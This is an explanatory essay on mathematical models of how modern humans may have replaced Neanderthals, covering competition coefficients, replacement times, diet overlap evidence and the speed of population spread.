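When both populations can grow from small numbers, neither can eliminate the other, because whichever becomes rare starts to recover. When neither can, the population that is already common keeps the other out.

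### A valley for 100 Neanderthals or 110 modern humans

Suppose a valley can support 100 Neanderthals or 110 modern humans, and either group would grow by 30% per generation if the valley were empty. The table shows what happens when the two competition coefficients are equal.

| Both coefficients | Growth of a few modern humans among 100 Neanderthals | Growth of a few Neanderthals among 110 modern humans | Outcome |
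|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.7% per generation | −3.0% per generation | Modern humans win |
| 0.5 | +16.4% | +13.5% | Both persist |
| 1.5 | −10.9% | −19.5% | Starting numbers decide |

With coefficients of 1, the valley ends up with 110 modern humans and no Neanderthals. With coefficients of 0.5, the populations settle at 60 Neanderthals and 80 modern humans. The Neanderthals lose two-fifths of their population and then stop declining.

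With competition coefficients of 1.5, modern humans win only if they start with at least 62 people for every 100 Neanderthals. A band of 10 would die out, but a group of 70 arriving at once would take over the valley. This is the only one of the three cases in which the outcome depends on how many modern humans arrive. Under these conditions, the small early groups at sites like Ranis would have died out.

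Experiments with flour beetles may show a similar effect. For more than a decade, Thomas Park and his collaborators kept two species together in closed containers. One species always died out, but under some fixed conditions it was not always the same one. Hardin thought the reason was far from clear. If neither species could grow when rare, small accidents early on might have determined which one survived.

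If the two competition coefficients are equal, a 10% difference in carrying capacity guarantees replacement only when they lie between about 0.91 and 1.1. Below that range both populations persist, and above it the survivor depends on starting numbers. When the groups compete less, modern humans need a larger advantage. With coefficients of 0.5, the valley would have to support more than 200 modern humans for them to eliminate the Neanderthals. If the two- to tenfold increase in south-western France reflected a higher carrying capacity, fairly weak competition would have been enough for replacement there.

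Modern humans could also replace Neanderthals without having a higher carrying capacity. If the valley could support 100 of either group, but a were 1.2 and b were 0.8, modern humans would increase when rare and Neanderthals would not. The valley's population would be 100 both before and after the replacement.

### Why faster breeding is not enough

The growth rates in empty land, r_N and r_M, do not appear in the conditions for growing when rare. They affect how fast a population rises or falls, but not whether it rises or falls. (They can also shift the tipping point when starting numbers decide.)

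Suppose modern humans would grow by 60% per generation in an empty valley and Neanderthals by 30%. The valley can support 95 modern humans or 100 Neanderthals, and both competition coefficients are 1. If five of each settle there, modern humans make up about three-quarters of the population by the time the valley is nearly full. The total then settles between 95 and 100, where modern humans decline and Neanderthals increase until only Neanderthals remain.

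In Hardin's bank analogy, two customers earn interest at different rates, and when savings reach the limit, the bank takes the same proportion from both. The customer with the higher rate therefore keeps the advantage. Hardin's condition that one population multiplies faster must therefore still hold when the land is full. Larger families would have helped modern humans replace the Neanderthals only if more of their children still survived in crowded valleys and in years when food was scarce.

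The equations treat each carrying capacity as fixed, although people can raise it by learning new skills. They also have no separate term for the food supply. Roberts and Bricher add one, so that hunters can deplete the reindeer and then go hungry. The coefficients are the hardest part to apply to the Neanderthals, because no one can observe how much each group reduced the other's growth. Archaeologists can only look for signs that the two groups depended on the same land and food.

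### Did they live in the same places?

Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008) asked in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* whether climate or competition had reduced the Neanderthals' range. They compared a mostly mild period from 43,300 to 40,200 years ago, a very cold one that lasted until 38,600 years ago, and another mild one until 36,500 years ago.

For each period, the team collected the locations of radiocarbon-dated sites. They assigned Aurignacian sites to modern humans, and Mousterian, Châtelperronian and Bohunician sites to Neanderthals. A computer program then searched for rules that linked these locations to terrain and to simulated temperature and rainfall, and mapped where in Europe conditions suited each group. The team then applied the rules from one period to the climate of the next. If a group had kept the same way of life and only the climate had changed,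 the new map should match the group's sites from the later period.

In the first two periods, the areas suitable for Neanderthals and for modern humans overlapped broadly, except in southern Iberia, which suited only Neanderthals. In the last period, the Neanderthals' area shrank to parts of the Mediterranean, while the modern humans' area grew to cover most of central and southern Europe. But when Banks and colleagues applied their model of Neanderthal habitat from the cold period to the milder climate that followed, they found much more suitable land than the Neanderthals were using. They concluded that climate had not confined the Neanderthals to the south, and that competition with modern humans probably had.

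That conclusion depends on five Neanderthal sites from the last period. In the most favourable version of the test, four of the five fell within the predicted area, but this area covered 57% of the region studied. If five sites were placed at random, four or more would fall inside it about 28% of the time. The published table gives a probability of 0.058, which is the chance that all five would fall inside it. Banks and colleagues describe the match as statistically significant at the 5% level, but even 0.058 is above that threshold.

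The dates are also doubtful. Roberts and Bricher describe a later study of 11 supposedly late Neanderthal sites in Iberia, which rejected the dates from nine and found the other two to be over 10,000 years older than earlier estimates. They accept that no reliably dated Neanderthal site in Europe is younger than 39,000 years. If so, there were no Neanderthals left in the last of the three periods. But Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues date the end of Neanderthal tools in one Mediterranean region of Iberia to about 36,700 years ago. The broad overlap in the earliest period is more secure, because that is the only period whose Neanderthal map passed the study's own test of accuracy.

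Clive Finlayson and John Stewart have argued that the two groups had different habitats. In Roberts and Bricher's summary of their case, the animals at Neanderthal sites are more typical of forest than those at modern human sites, which suggests that the groups lived apart and competed little. In Finlayson's account, Neanderthals were woodland hunters who moved south as the cold returned. Their woodland eventually shifted to North Africa, but they could not cross the sea to follow it. He simulated this by dividing Iberia into 273 squares and treating Neanderthals as a warm-adapted woodland population and modern humans as a cold-adapted population of the plains.

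Roberts and Bricher give several reasons to doubt this. The account depends on Neanderthals having survived in Iberia until about 24,000 years ago, which the new dates rule out. Neanderthals also lived in central and western Europe when it was colder than today, and their limb proportions are consistent with adaptation to cold. When Roberts and Bricher plotted Finlayson's own population estimates against temperature, Neanderthal numbers fell after modern humans arrived, when temperatures were moderate, and not in the colder periods. The estimates come from a simulation rather than from counts of sites or people, which weakens this last argument.

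### Did they eat the same food?

Bone chemistry offers a more direct comparison. Collagen, the main protein in bone, reflects the protein a person ate over roughly the last ten years of life. The share of a heavy form of nitrogen rises with each step up the food chain. Meat-eaters therefore have more of it than plant-eaters, and people who eat a lot of freshwater fish can have even more.

Early studies found higher nitrogen values in modern humans than in Neanderthals. Some researchers took this as evidence that modern humans had a broader diet that included fish. In the equations, this extra food could raise modern humans' carrying capacity and reduce their competition with Neanderthals.

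*Isotopic analyses suggest mammoth and plant in the diet* cautions that the comparison may be too simple, because the bones came from different places and researchers did not always check local nitrogen levels. *Neandertal versus Modern Human Dietary Responses to Climatic Fluctuations* gives another possible explanation, a general rise in nitrogen values among land animals between 35,000 and 31,000 years ago. It also notes that some Neanderthals, especially around the Mediterranean, ate a variety of foods, possibly including seafood.

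*Stable isotopes reveal patterns of diet and mobility in the last Neandertals* (Wißing, Rougier and colleagues, 2019) avoided the problem of location by comparing bones from a single cave at Goyet in Belgium. The two modern humans had nitrogen values of 10.9 and 11.4, slightly below the Neanderthal average of 11.8, with no sign that they ate fish. Mammoth and reindeer were the most important prey for both groups, each supplying about 25–30% of the modern humans' meat protein. Both animals lived in open, cold country, which does not fit the idea that Neanderthals everywhere were woodland hunters.

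Two people are a very small sample, however. Radiocarbon dates also place them thousands of years after most of the Neanderthals from the cave, so they did not compete with those Neanderthals for the food they both ate. Sulphur in the bones, which varies with local geology, suggests that the Goyet Neanderthals got much of their food from outside the area, while Neanderthals at nearby Spy ate locally. Two groups that preferred the same prey could still have hunted it in different places.

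In *The ecology, subsistence and diet of ~45,000-year-old Homo sapiens at Ilsenhöhle*, Smith, Ruebens and colleagues (2024) analysed 10 human remains from Ranis and found that these early modern humans lived mainly on large land mammals in cold steppe or tundra. So at least some of the first modern humans to arrive hunted the same kind of game as the Neanderthals in Belgium.

Fabre, Condemi and colleagues (2011), in *Neanderthals versus Modern Humans*, looked for the same pattern across Europe, using published values from 19 Neanderthals, 61 modern humans and 519 animals. They modelled each group's diet as a mixture of three sources and found no significant difference overall between Neanderthals and the modern humans of the same period. They found a significant difference in south-western Europe, but it depended on a single modern human bone.

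The method cannot identify foods with much precision. The largest source in both groups' diets had the chemical values of fish, but Fabre and colleagues note that mammoth meat could have similar values. Researchers still disagree about why Neanderthals have such high nitrogen values. Guil‐Guerrero (2026), in *Reassessing the Larval Consumption Hypothesis in Neanderthal Diet*, tested a recent suggestion that they ate fly larvae from rotting carcasses. He found that larvae would often have had to supply more than 40% of their protein, and in many scenarios more than 100%, which is impossible.

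The chemical evidence supports a large overlap in diet between Neanderthals and modern humans, at least in the colder parts of Europe, and gives little support to the idea that the first modern humans there depended on fish. But a large overlap in diet does not mean that the competition coefficient was 1. If it was 0.8, for instance, competition alone would have eliminated the Neanderthals only if the land could support over 25% more modern humans than Neanderthals.

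### Was there too little food for both?

Two populations can eat the same food without competing if there is more than enough of it. Fabre and colleagues cite evidence that large game, especially hoofed animals, declined from about 50,000 years ago. They suggest that this left Neanderthals close to their carrying capacity when modern humans arrived, although they draw no conclusion about whether competition caused the extinction. Roberts and Bricher, by contrast, cite evidence that resources did not decline significantly during the period.

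Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues found longer overlaps in regions with more small and medium-sized game, as we would expect if food was limited and the two groups competed for it. They suggest that plentiful game slowed competitive exclusion. In the Lotka-Volterra equations, doubling the game for both groups would double both carrying capacities. The same group would still win, but it would take longer because it would have more people to displace. Another possible explanation is that richer regions had more people and therefore more sites, which would make archaeologists more likely to find very early modern humans and very late Neanderthals there.

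Modern humans also tended to appear earliest in the regions where Neanderthals lasted longest. This suggests that both groups did best on the same productive land, but it doesn't show that they used the same valleys at the same time. Most of the sites in the study have gaps between the Neanderthal and modern human layers. Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues reply that groups in different parts of a region would still have depended on the same ecosystem.

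The evidence for competition is weakest in the four regions where Neanderthal tools disappear before modern human tools appear. Unless archaeologists have missed earlier modern humans there, competition within these regions cannot explain why the Neanderthals disappeared from them. On average, these regions could support 49% less small game and 41% less medium-sized game than the others. Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues suspect that poor or unstable food supplies had already broken the connections between Neanderthal groups, but they do not rule out competitive exclusion elsewhere in Europe.

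## How long does a small difference in births or deaths take to replace a population?

Competition that favours modern humans can still be too slow to explain the Neanderthals' disappearance within 2,000 to 10,000 years. If the two populations share the same land and food, the time one takes to replace the other depends far more on the gap between their birth or death rates than on how many of each there were at the start.

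### The replacement-time formula

Suppose that crowding affects Neanderthals and modern humans equally. Both have children at the same rate, F, which falls as the land fills up. The only difference is that Neanderthals die at a slightly higher rate:

Neanderthal growth rate = F − Neanderthal death rate

modern human growth rate = F − modern human death rate

The ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals grows at the difference between these two rates. F cancels out, which leaves only the difference in death rates, s. So the ratio grows at the same pace whether the land is full or half empty, and a hard winter that kills the same share of each group does not change it. As in Hardin's bank, the ratio grows exponentially:

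ratio after time t = starting ratio × e^(s × t)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Rearranging gives the time needed to reach any chosen ratio:

t = ln(final ratio / starting ratio) / s

The natural logarithm, ln, of a factor is the power to which e must be raised to equal that factor. It is about 2.3 for a factor of 10 and about 6.9 for a factor of 1,000. The difference s is the *demographic edge*. A difference in births has the same effect as an equal difference in deaths, as long as it persists when the land is crowded.

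Suppose there are already 10 modern humans per Neanderthal, the edge is 2%, and replacement is complete when there are 10,000 modern humans per Neanderthal:

t = ln(10,000 / 10) / 0.02 ≈ 345

The replacement time depends on whether the advantage is measured per year or per generation. An advantage of 2% per year leads to replacement in 345 years, but 2% per generation takes 345 generations, or about 8,600 years. Stating only "2%" therefore leaves the replacement time uncertain by a factor of 25.

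If modern humans instead start with one person for every ten Neanderthals, they need another 230 units of time to reach ten to one. The total is then about 576 years with an annual advantage, or 14,400 years with an advantage per generation. The second figure is longer than any of the estimates of how long the two groups shared Europe.

| Edge per generation | From 1 modern human per 10 Neanderthals | From equal numbers | From 10 modern humans per Neanderthal |
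|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28,800 years | 23,000 years | 17,300 years |
| 2% | 14,400 years | 11,500 years | 8,600 years |
| 5% | 5,800 years | 4,600 years | 3,500 years |
| 10% | 2,900 years | 2,300 years | 1,700 years |

The final ratio of 10,000 is a convention, because an exponential decline never reaches zero and a modeller has to choose when to count the Neanderthals as gone. That point depends on how many people the land can support. In the valley from the previous section, which can support 100 Neanderthals or 110 modern humans, one Neanderthal is left when the ratio reaches 110. The difference in carrying capacity gives modern humans an advantage of just under 3% per generation, so 10 modern humans arriving among 100 Neanderthals would need about 6,000 years to replace them. In practice, chance would decide the fate of the last few Neanderthals.

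### Why a head start matters less than an edge

Replacement time depends on the logarithm of the starting numbers and is inversely proportional to the edge. With an edge of 2% per generation, replacement takes 115 fewer generations if ten times as many modern humans arrive. Doubling the edge to 4% halves the time, a reduction of 288 generations if modern humans start at a tenth of the Neanderthals' number.

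The same formula also gives the edge needed for replacement within a given time. To go from one modern human per ten Neanderthals to 10,000 per Neanderthal in 5,000 years, or 200 generations, modern humans needed an edge of 5.8% per generation. If they had started with ten people per Neanderthal, they would still have needed 3.5%. Raising the starting ratio a hundredfold therefore reduces the necessary edge by only two-fifths.

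The dispute over the tenfold figure for south-western France therefore matters less for the timing. If modern humans started with five people per Neanderthal instead of ten, replacement with an edge of 2% per generation would take 35 more generations, or under 900 years. The rarity of early modern human sites is also a weak objection, because a small founding population only delays replacement, provided that the founders survive.

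An advantage of 5.8% per generation is about 0.23% per year. If 3% of modern humans died each year, 3.23% of Neanderthals would have to die each year to produce that difference. In a population of constant size, those death rates correspond to average lifespans of 33 and 31 years. Archaeologists would struggle to detect such a small difference from the few skeletons that survive.

### Zubrow's simulations and the missing unit

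An often-repeated claim is that a 2% difference in mortality could have driven the Neanderthals extinct in 30 generations. It comes from the archaeologist Ezra Zubrow, who published simulations of the replacement in 1989 and 2000.

Roberts and Bricher review Zubrow's 1989 and 2000 models. In the 1989 model, Zubrow varied the starting sizes and growth rates of the two populations, the chance that they met, and the rate at which one replaced the other. In more than 300 trials, the Neanderthals almost always disappeared between 2,500 and 7,500 years after contact, and only a small set of values let the two populations coexist for long. The 2000 model added age structure and separate settings for fertility and mortality. When Neanderthal mortality was about 2% higher and the groups interacted directly, the Neanderthals went extinct after 1,000 to 7,500 years.

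Zubrow concluded from the 1989 model that the Neanderthals died out because their population was small and faced competition, not because they were poorly adapted. But Zubrow assumed that contact with modern humans always put Neanderthals at a disadvantage, so the model could not show that numbers alone were enough to cause the extinction. According to Roberts and Bricher, Zubrow also did not publish the equations, which makes the results hard for others to check.

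In her review *Demography and the Palaeolithic archaeological record*, French attributes to the 1989 model the finding that 1–2% more mortality could lead to extinction in "as little as 30 generations", or about 1,000 years. Roberts and Bricher associate the 2% and the 1,000 years with the 2000 model. In both reviews, 1,000 years is the fastest result rather than the typical one, and neither gives the unit of the 2%.

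The replacement-time formula can be used to test the possible meanings of "2% higher" mortality. At 1% per year, the ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals would grow about 22,000-fold in 1,000 years, enough for replacement. At 2% per generation, the ratio would not double in 30 generations. It would not double in that time either if Neanderthals had 2% more deaths than modern humans, for instance 3.06 deaths per 100 people per year instead of 3. The fastest result therefore fits an annual difference of one or two percentage points, unless direct contact caused most of the decline in Zubrow's model and the extra mortality only a little.

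An annual difference of two percentage points in death rates isn't small. Annual death rates of 3% for modern humans and 5% for Neanderthals correspond to average lifespans of 33 and 20 years in populations of constant size. With that difference, the ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals would rise by 65% every generation. Anyone who cites the 30 generations as proof that a tiny disadvantage was enough is probably treating an annual difference as if it were a difference per generation.

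### How small was the difference in Flores's model?

In *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction* (1998), the physicist Flores gave Neanderthals and modern humans the same birth rate, which falls as their combined number rises, and slightly different death rates. The formula for replacement time follows from these assumptions. He expressed the difference as a "similarity" between 0 and 1, the modern human death rate divided by the Neanderthal one, and estimated it at 0.992 to 0.997. The modern human death rate would have been 0.3% to 0.8% lower.

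Flores took the time to extinction, 5,000 to 10,000 years, from fossil evidence. He combined it with an average lifespan of 30 to 40 years to calculate the difference in death rates. His model therefore does not independently support the dates, although Roberts and Bricher describe it as demonstrating that a slightly higher death rate is enough to explain extinction in that time.

Flores also defined the time to extinction as 1 divided by the edge. In that time the ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals grows only by a factor of e, or about 2.7. If there were 10 modern humans for every 100 Neanderthals at the start, there would be 27 for every 100 at the supposed extinction, and Neanderthals would still be the large majority. Reaching 10,000 modern humans per Neanderthal would take 11.5 times as long, or roughly 58,000 to 115,000 years.

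Modern humans would have needed a death rate about 3.5% to 9% lower to complete the replacement in 5,000 to 10,000 years from the same start. With Flores's lifespans, they would have lived one to four years longer on average. The corrected difference is more than ten times as large as his, but it is still modest. His broader argument that a slight disadvantage could have been fatal therefore still holds.

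Flores noted that his similarity value was close to the ratio of Neanderthal to modern human blows per stage in toolmaking. By his account, Neanderthals made a flint knife with 111 blows in four stages and modern humans with 251 blows in nine stages, which gives a ratio of 0.995. The match is a coincidence, since blows per stage have no known connection with death rates. More usefully, he added a constant inflow of modern humans to the equations and found that the Neanderthals still disappeared, though the time this took would change.

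### Models without a simple race

In 2000, Faria published a model with three equations, for Neanderthals, modern humans and the resources they lived on. He tested competition, genocide, disease and interbreeding, and concluded that none was sufficient to explain the extinction. In his model the two populations could coexist. Roberts and Bricher object that the conditions for coexistence may come from the form of his equations rather than from archaeological data. The same objection applies to Flores, whose equations rule out coexistence by assuming that crowding affects both populations equally.

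Sørensen's 2011 model followed the Neanderthal population year by year and divided deaths among several causes, including food shortage and climate. Roberts and Bricher report that he found both of those causes insufficient to explain the Neanderthals' disappearance and suspected an infectious disease brought by modern humans. French emphasises another result, that the modern human population could keep growing in a harsh climate around 45,000 years ago because deaths in childbirth and hunting accidents were 1% lower. These accounts are compatible, because a small reduction in deaths could explain why modern humans flourished in bad conditions without explaining what happened to the Neanderthals.

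To include disease in the replacement-time formula, we can add up the edge over time instead of treating it as constant. An epidemic that kills half of the Neanderthals and no modern humans doubles the ratio at once, whereas an edge of 2% per generation would take 35 generations to double it. Going from one modern human per ten Neanderthals to 10,000 per Neanderthal would take about 17 such epidemics, and survivors often have some resistance. A single epidemic could have shortened the replacement by centuries, but it could not have completed the replacement unless it killed nearly all the Neanderthals or left their groups too small to recover.

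The edge can also be added up when it changes direction. If modern humans have an edge of 4% per generation in mild periods and Neanderthals have one of 2% in cold periods of the same total length, modern humans have an average edge of 1%. That is too small to complete the replacement within any estimate of the overlap, unless the final ratio is much lower or modern humans start with a huge majority.

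### Four causes, one date

Roberts and Bricher compared explanations using their own model, which adds reindeer to the Lotka-Volterra equations. In the model, as reindeer become more plentiful, people have more children and fewer people die, and the land can support a larger population. Other terms represent the direct harm that Neanderthals and modern humans do to each other, called *interference*, and the arrival of more modern humans from outside.

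Roberts and Bricher set the start of their simulations at 44,000 years ago, with 20,000 Neanderthals, 200,000 reindeer and no modern humans. Modern humans then arrived and quickly grew to their limit of 50,000. In a baseline run, Neanderthals had a slightly higher minimum death rate (the rate when food is abundant) than modern humans, and neither group interfered with the other. Both populations survived. Roberts and Bricher then found four single changes to this run that each made the Neanderthals disappear after 5,000 years.

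| Cause tested | Change that ended the Neanderthals in 5,000 years | Roberts and Bricher's view |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling climate | Birth rate, death rate and carrying capacity about 20% worse | Unlikely as the only cause, because Neanderthals tolerated cold |
| Higher minimum death rate | 4.1% per year, against 3% for modern humans | Probably too large to be the only cause |
| Higher death rate at any level of food | A disadvantage of about 6% in the setting that links deaths to food | Possible, but no archaeological evidence yet |
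| Interference | About 1.6 times as harmful to Neanderthals as to modern humans | Possible, but no archaeological evidence yet |

They also write that the minimum death rate must be about 25% higher for Neanderthals, but 4.1% is 37% higher than 3%. The larger figure makes a higher death rate even less plausible as the only cause.

Roberts and Bricher conclude that a model's agreement with the dates is not enough to establish the cause. Their equations have 21 adjustable values, not counting the starting populations, and the simulations mainly had to match a single extinction date. They say that for any reasonable starting number of Neanderthals, a modeller could find other values that produce the same 5,000-year span. Several weaker causes could also combine to produce it.

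Each population in the equations has its own carrying capacity, so 50,000 modern humans do not lower the number of Neanderthals that can be supported. Modern humans could still harm the Neanderthals by depleting the reindeer, but the herds stay at full size in these simulations. That leaves only interference, which Roberts and Bricher set to zero in the other three runs. Although they do not point this out, the Neanderthals in those runs would have died out at about the same time if modern humans had never come to Europe.

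In the run with the higher minimum death rate, the Neanderthals decline because their deaths exceed their births, whatever their neighbours do, although Roberts and Bricher treat this as a form of competition. Under shared crowding, an advantage of 1.1 percentage points per year would take modern humans from one per ten Neanderthals to 10,000 per Neanderthal in about 1,050 years. In the Roberts and Bricher model it takes 5,000 years, and in the baseline run, where the difference is smaller, the Neanderthals never die out. The replacement-time formula is reliable only if modern humans used the space and food that Neanderthals needed. If they used only part of it, the advantage would shrink as Neanderthals became rarer, and could disappear while some were still alive.

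Population size has a more direct effect under interference. In that run, Neanderthal losses per head are proportional to the number of modern humans, so 50,000 modern humans do 50 times as much damage as 1,000. A larger population therefore increases the modern humans' advantage as well as giving them a head start. Violence, disease and exclusion from hunting grounds could all work this way.

### Estimating the edge from data

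Fitting a model to the whole course of a replacement, instead of only its end, can help narrow down the causes. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues, 2025) does this for the spread of farming into eastern Iberia, Denmark and the Japanese island of Kyushu.

The model is a version of the Lotka-Volterra equations in which a proportion of the hunter-gatherers lost through contact with farmers become farmers, and more farmers can arrive from outside. Those lost include people who moved away, because emigration and death look the same in the data.

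The team used the number of radiocarbon dates from each group as a rough measure of its population over time. They ran the model many times with different growth rates, losses and starting numbers, turned each result into a simulated set of dates, and kept the runs whose dates most resembled the real ones. They repeated this in stages, each time searching near the best values from the previous stage. In all three regions, the best runs began with about one farmer for every seven hunter-gatherers. The ranges in the table contain 95% of the accepted results.

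| Region | Radiocarbon dates | Farmers outnumber hunter-gatherers after | Hunter-gatherers disappear after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Iberia | 69 | 175 years (137–213) | 341 years (262–424) |
| Denmark | 102 | 458 years (387–527) | 735 years (669–795) |
| Kyushu | 58 | 417 years (315–513) | 523 years (389–651) |

Hunter-gatherers were still present at the end of the study period in more than half of the accepted Danish runs, so the average of 735 years makes their disappearance look more certain than it was.

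Applying the replacement-time formula to the years before farmers became the majority gives them an average edge of about 1.2% per year in Iberia and 0.4–0.5% in Denmark and Kyushu. These edges are two to five times the 0.23% per year needed to replace the Neanderthals in 5,000 years from a similar start. A minority of newcomers can evidently overtake a resident population in a few centuries. But the farmers' edge reflects immigration and hunter-gatherers taking up farming, as well as births and deaths. Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues think immigration was probably important in Iberia and Denmark, because the growth rates they estimated there were higher than early farmers usually achieved through births alone.

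The dates constrain the timing much better than the causes. Most estimates of individual parameters, such as losses from contact or the share of hunter-gatherers who became farmers, have wide ranges. Very different combinations of values can produce nearly the same rise and fall in dates. Roberts and Bricher found the same problem with a single date of extinction. Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues also considered only cases in which farmers survive in the long run, so they could estimate how the replacement happened but could not test whether it was likely.

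Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues suggest applying the model to the Neanderthals but note that the quality of the data limits this, and the limit is severe. For the farmers, they discarded every date with a standard error above 120 years and could usually rely on the original excavators to identify which group had left the remains. Neanderthal dates lie close to the end of radiocarbon's range, and archaeologists still disagree about who made the Châtelperronian. Assigning Châtelperronian sites to the wrong population would distort the model's estimates of both the size of the advantage and the date at which it began to matter.

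## How fast could modern humans spread through occupied territory?

The replacement-time formula assumes that every modern human in Europe competes with every Neanderthal from the start, but competition could begin in each region only when modern humans arrived there. If competition ended the Neanderthals across Europe, the process took at least as long as modern humans needed to cross the continent, and the Neanderthals already living there could have slowed them down.

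### How a growing population advances

Suppose modern humans live along the eastern edge of an empty continent. They raise more children than they need to replace themselves, and some of the children settle a few valleys away, in no particular direction. Those who go east join a crowded population that has stopped growing. Those who go west find room and raise large families, and some of their children move further west. The edge of the population therefore advances even if nobody intends to travel in that direction. It settles at a steady speed:

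speed = 2 × √(r × D)

Here r is the growth rate in empty land, and D is the *diffusion coefficient*, a measure of how far people move at random. The statistician Ronald Fisher published the formula in 1937 for the spread of an advantageous gene, and it applies equally well to the spread of people.

To find D, square the typical distance between a parent's birthplace and a child's, then divide by four times the length of a generation. If the distance is 50 km and a generation is 25 years, D is 2,500 / 100, or 25 square kilometres per year. With growth of 1% per year, the speed is:

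2 × √(0.01 × 25) = 1 km per year

At that speed, modern humans would cover 4,000 km, about the distance from the Levant to the Atlantic coast of Portugal, in 4,000 years.

The formula comes from the shape of the advancing edge. Ahead of the main population, the number of people falls by a constant proportion with each kilometre. If we call that proportion k, the edge moves at this speed:

r / k + D × k

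The first term is the advance due to growth. On a gentle slope (a small k), a little growth moves a given density a long way forward. The second term is the advance due to movement, which is faster on a steep slope because many more people move into the emptier land than move back. The sum is smallest when k is √(r / D), and a population that starts from a limited area settles at this minimum speed. In the example, this k is 0.02 per kilometre, and growth and movement each contribute half a kilometre per year.

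Some archaeological dates suggest a faster advance. Shao, Wegener and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction of human dispersal during Aurignacian on pan-European scale*, put the first Aurignacian people in Europe at around 43,000 to 42,000 years ago. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* gives about 42,000 years ago, plus or minus 1,000, for their arrival in Cantabria in northern Spain. Cantabria is about 2,400 km from the lower Danube, so if the journey took 1,000 years, the front moved at 2.4 km per year. With the same growth rate, this would require children to settle about 120 km from their parents' birthplaces, even in empty land. That distance may not be much for mobile hunters. But the dating errors are as large as the interval, so the true speed could have been much lower. Modern humans had also reached parts of Europe before the Aurignacian, and a way of making tools can spread among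 people already there.

### How residents slow the front

The first modern humans to enter a valley full of Neanderthals don't grow at the empty-land rate. Their growth rate comes from the Lotka-Volterra equations:

r × (1 − b × K_N / K_M)

We can estimate the front's speed in occupied land by using this growth rate in the wave formula. If the competition coefficient b is 1 and the land supports 2% more modern humans than Neanderthals, growth at the front falls from 1% to about 0.02% per year, and the speed falls to 0.14 km per year. If the land supports ten times as many modern humans as Neanderthals, the front moves at 95% of its speed in empty land.

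| Modern human capacity, relative to Neanderthal capacity | Growth at the front, per year | Speed, km per year | Time to cover 4,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 times | 0.02% | 0.14 | 28,600 years |
| 1.1 times | 0.09% | 0.30 | 13,300 years |
| 1.5 times | 0.33% | 0.58 | 6,900 years |
| 2 times | 0.50% | 0.71 | 5,700 years |
| 4 times | 0.75% | 0.87 | 4,600 years |
| 10 times | 0.90% | 0.95 | 4,200 years |
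| Empty land | 1.00% | 1.00 | 4,000 years |

These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured r or D for these populations. With these values, modern humans would need nearly three times the Neanderthals' capacity to cover the distance in 5,000 years, but only about 1.2 times to cover it in 10,000. If the increase in south-western France reflected a difference in capacity, the crossing time would be only 1,500 years shorter, at most, for a tenfold increase than for a twofold one.

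Modern humans can advance quickly without replacing the Neanderthals. If both competition coefficients are 0.5, modern humans with a 2% higher capacity advance at 0.71 km per year, but the Neanderthals survive alongside them.

Mathematicians call this a *linear estimate*. It considers only the front of the wave, where modern humans are too few to affect the Neanderthals or one another. The formula fails when modern humans can't increase from small numbers, because it then requires the square root of a negative number. The front may still advance in that case if the population behind it is large enough to send, all at once, enough people to take over the next valley. In the earlier example with coefficients of 1.5, a group of 70 could do this but a band of 10 could not.

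The estimate can also be too low. If modern humans harm Neanderthals much more than Neanderthals harm them, they reduce the Neanderthal population just ahead of the main advance, which makes it easier to advance further. A few people who travel very far can also speed up the spread by founding settlements well beyond the front.

Chance, by contrast, slows the spread. With a 2% higher capacity, a band of 25 at the front would gain about one person every eight generations, and one bad winter could undo centuries of growth. The true crossing time would then probably be longer than 28,600 years, if the front advanced at all.

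In the ecocultural models of the next section, culture can raise carrying capacities, and the advance can split into two waves.

### Can the speed reveal the advantage?

The table shows the speed of spread for a given advantage. Archaeologists would like to estimate the size of the advantage from the dates of the spread, but growth and movement are also unknown.

Currat and Excoffier (2004) simulated the spread of modern humans through Neanderthal territory in *Modern Humans Did Not Admix with Neanderthals during Their Range Expansion*. They divided Europe, the Near East and North Africa into 7,500 squares, each 50 km wide. At the start, Neanderthals filled 3,500 of the squares to capacity, and modern humans occupied a single square near the border between Saudi Arabia and Jordan. The modern humans multiplied and competed with any Neanderthals in the same square, and some of the women moved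 to neighbouring squares each generation. The model counts only women because Currat and Excoffier designed it to study mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Nuclear DNA has since contradicted their conclusion that the two populations hardly interbred, but their assumptions about density and competition are still informative.

In the basic scenario, each square could support 40 modern human women or 10 Neanderthal women. Currat and Excoffier assumed this fourfold difference because they supposed that modern humans made better use of local resources. They also assumed the speed, choosing the growth rate, the rate of movement and the Neanderthal carrying capacity so that the spread would take about 500 generations, or 12,500 years.

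Three of the alternative scenarios show how these assumptions trade off against each other. The last column below gives the result of the wave formula for each scenario's settings, with a competition coefficient of 1.

| Scenario | Modern human growth per generation | Women who move each generation | Capacity advantage | Time to spread in the simulation | Speed by the wave formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
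| Basic | 40% | 25% | 4 times | About 12,500 years | 0.55 km per year |
| Faster growth | 80% | 25% | 1.6 times | About 12,500 years | 0.55 km per year |
| More movement | 40% | 50% | 1.6 times | About 12,500 years | 0.55 km per year |
| Shorter timetable | 60% | 35% | 4 times | About 8,000 years | 0.79 km per year |

The linear formula gives the same speed for the three scenarios with the same timetable. It predicts about 8,600 years for the fourth, close to the simulated time, so it describes these simulations well. When Currat and Excoffier doubled growth or movement, they had to raise the Neanderthal capacity from 10 to 25 women per square to slow the front down again. A spread lasting 12,500 years therefore fits a numerical advantage of either 4 times or 1.6 times, and we can't tell from the dates which is right.

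The length of the overlap within each square might distinguish the scenarios. The overlap lasted 6 to 12 generations (150 to 300 years) in the scenarios with a fourfold advantage, and 21 to 37 generations (525 to 925 years) in the others. Archaeologists would need dates accurate to within a few centuries, from sites that both groups used, to tell these apart.

The two groups overlap for longer in a region than in a single square, because the front takes time to cross the region. At 0.55 km per year, it crosses a region 500 km wide in about 900 years. Adding the longest overlap within a square gives a regional overlap of less than 2,000 years. This is close to Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues' stricter estimate for the lower Danube, but well short of their longer estimate of 4,800 years. If the longer estimate is right, something other than a steadily moving front kept both groups in the region.

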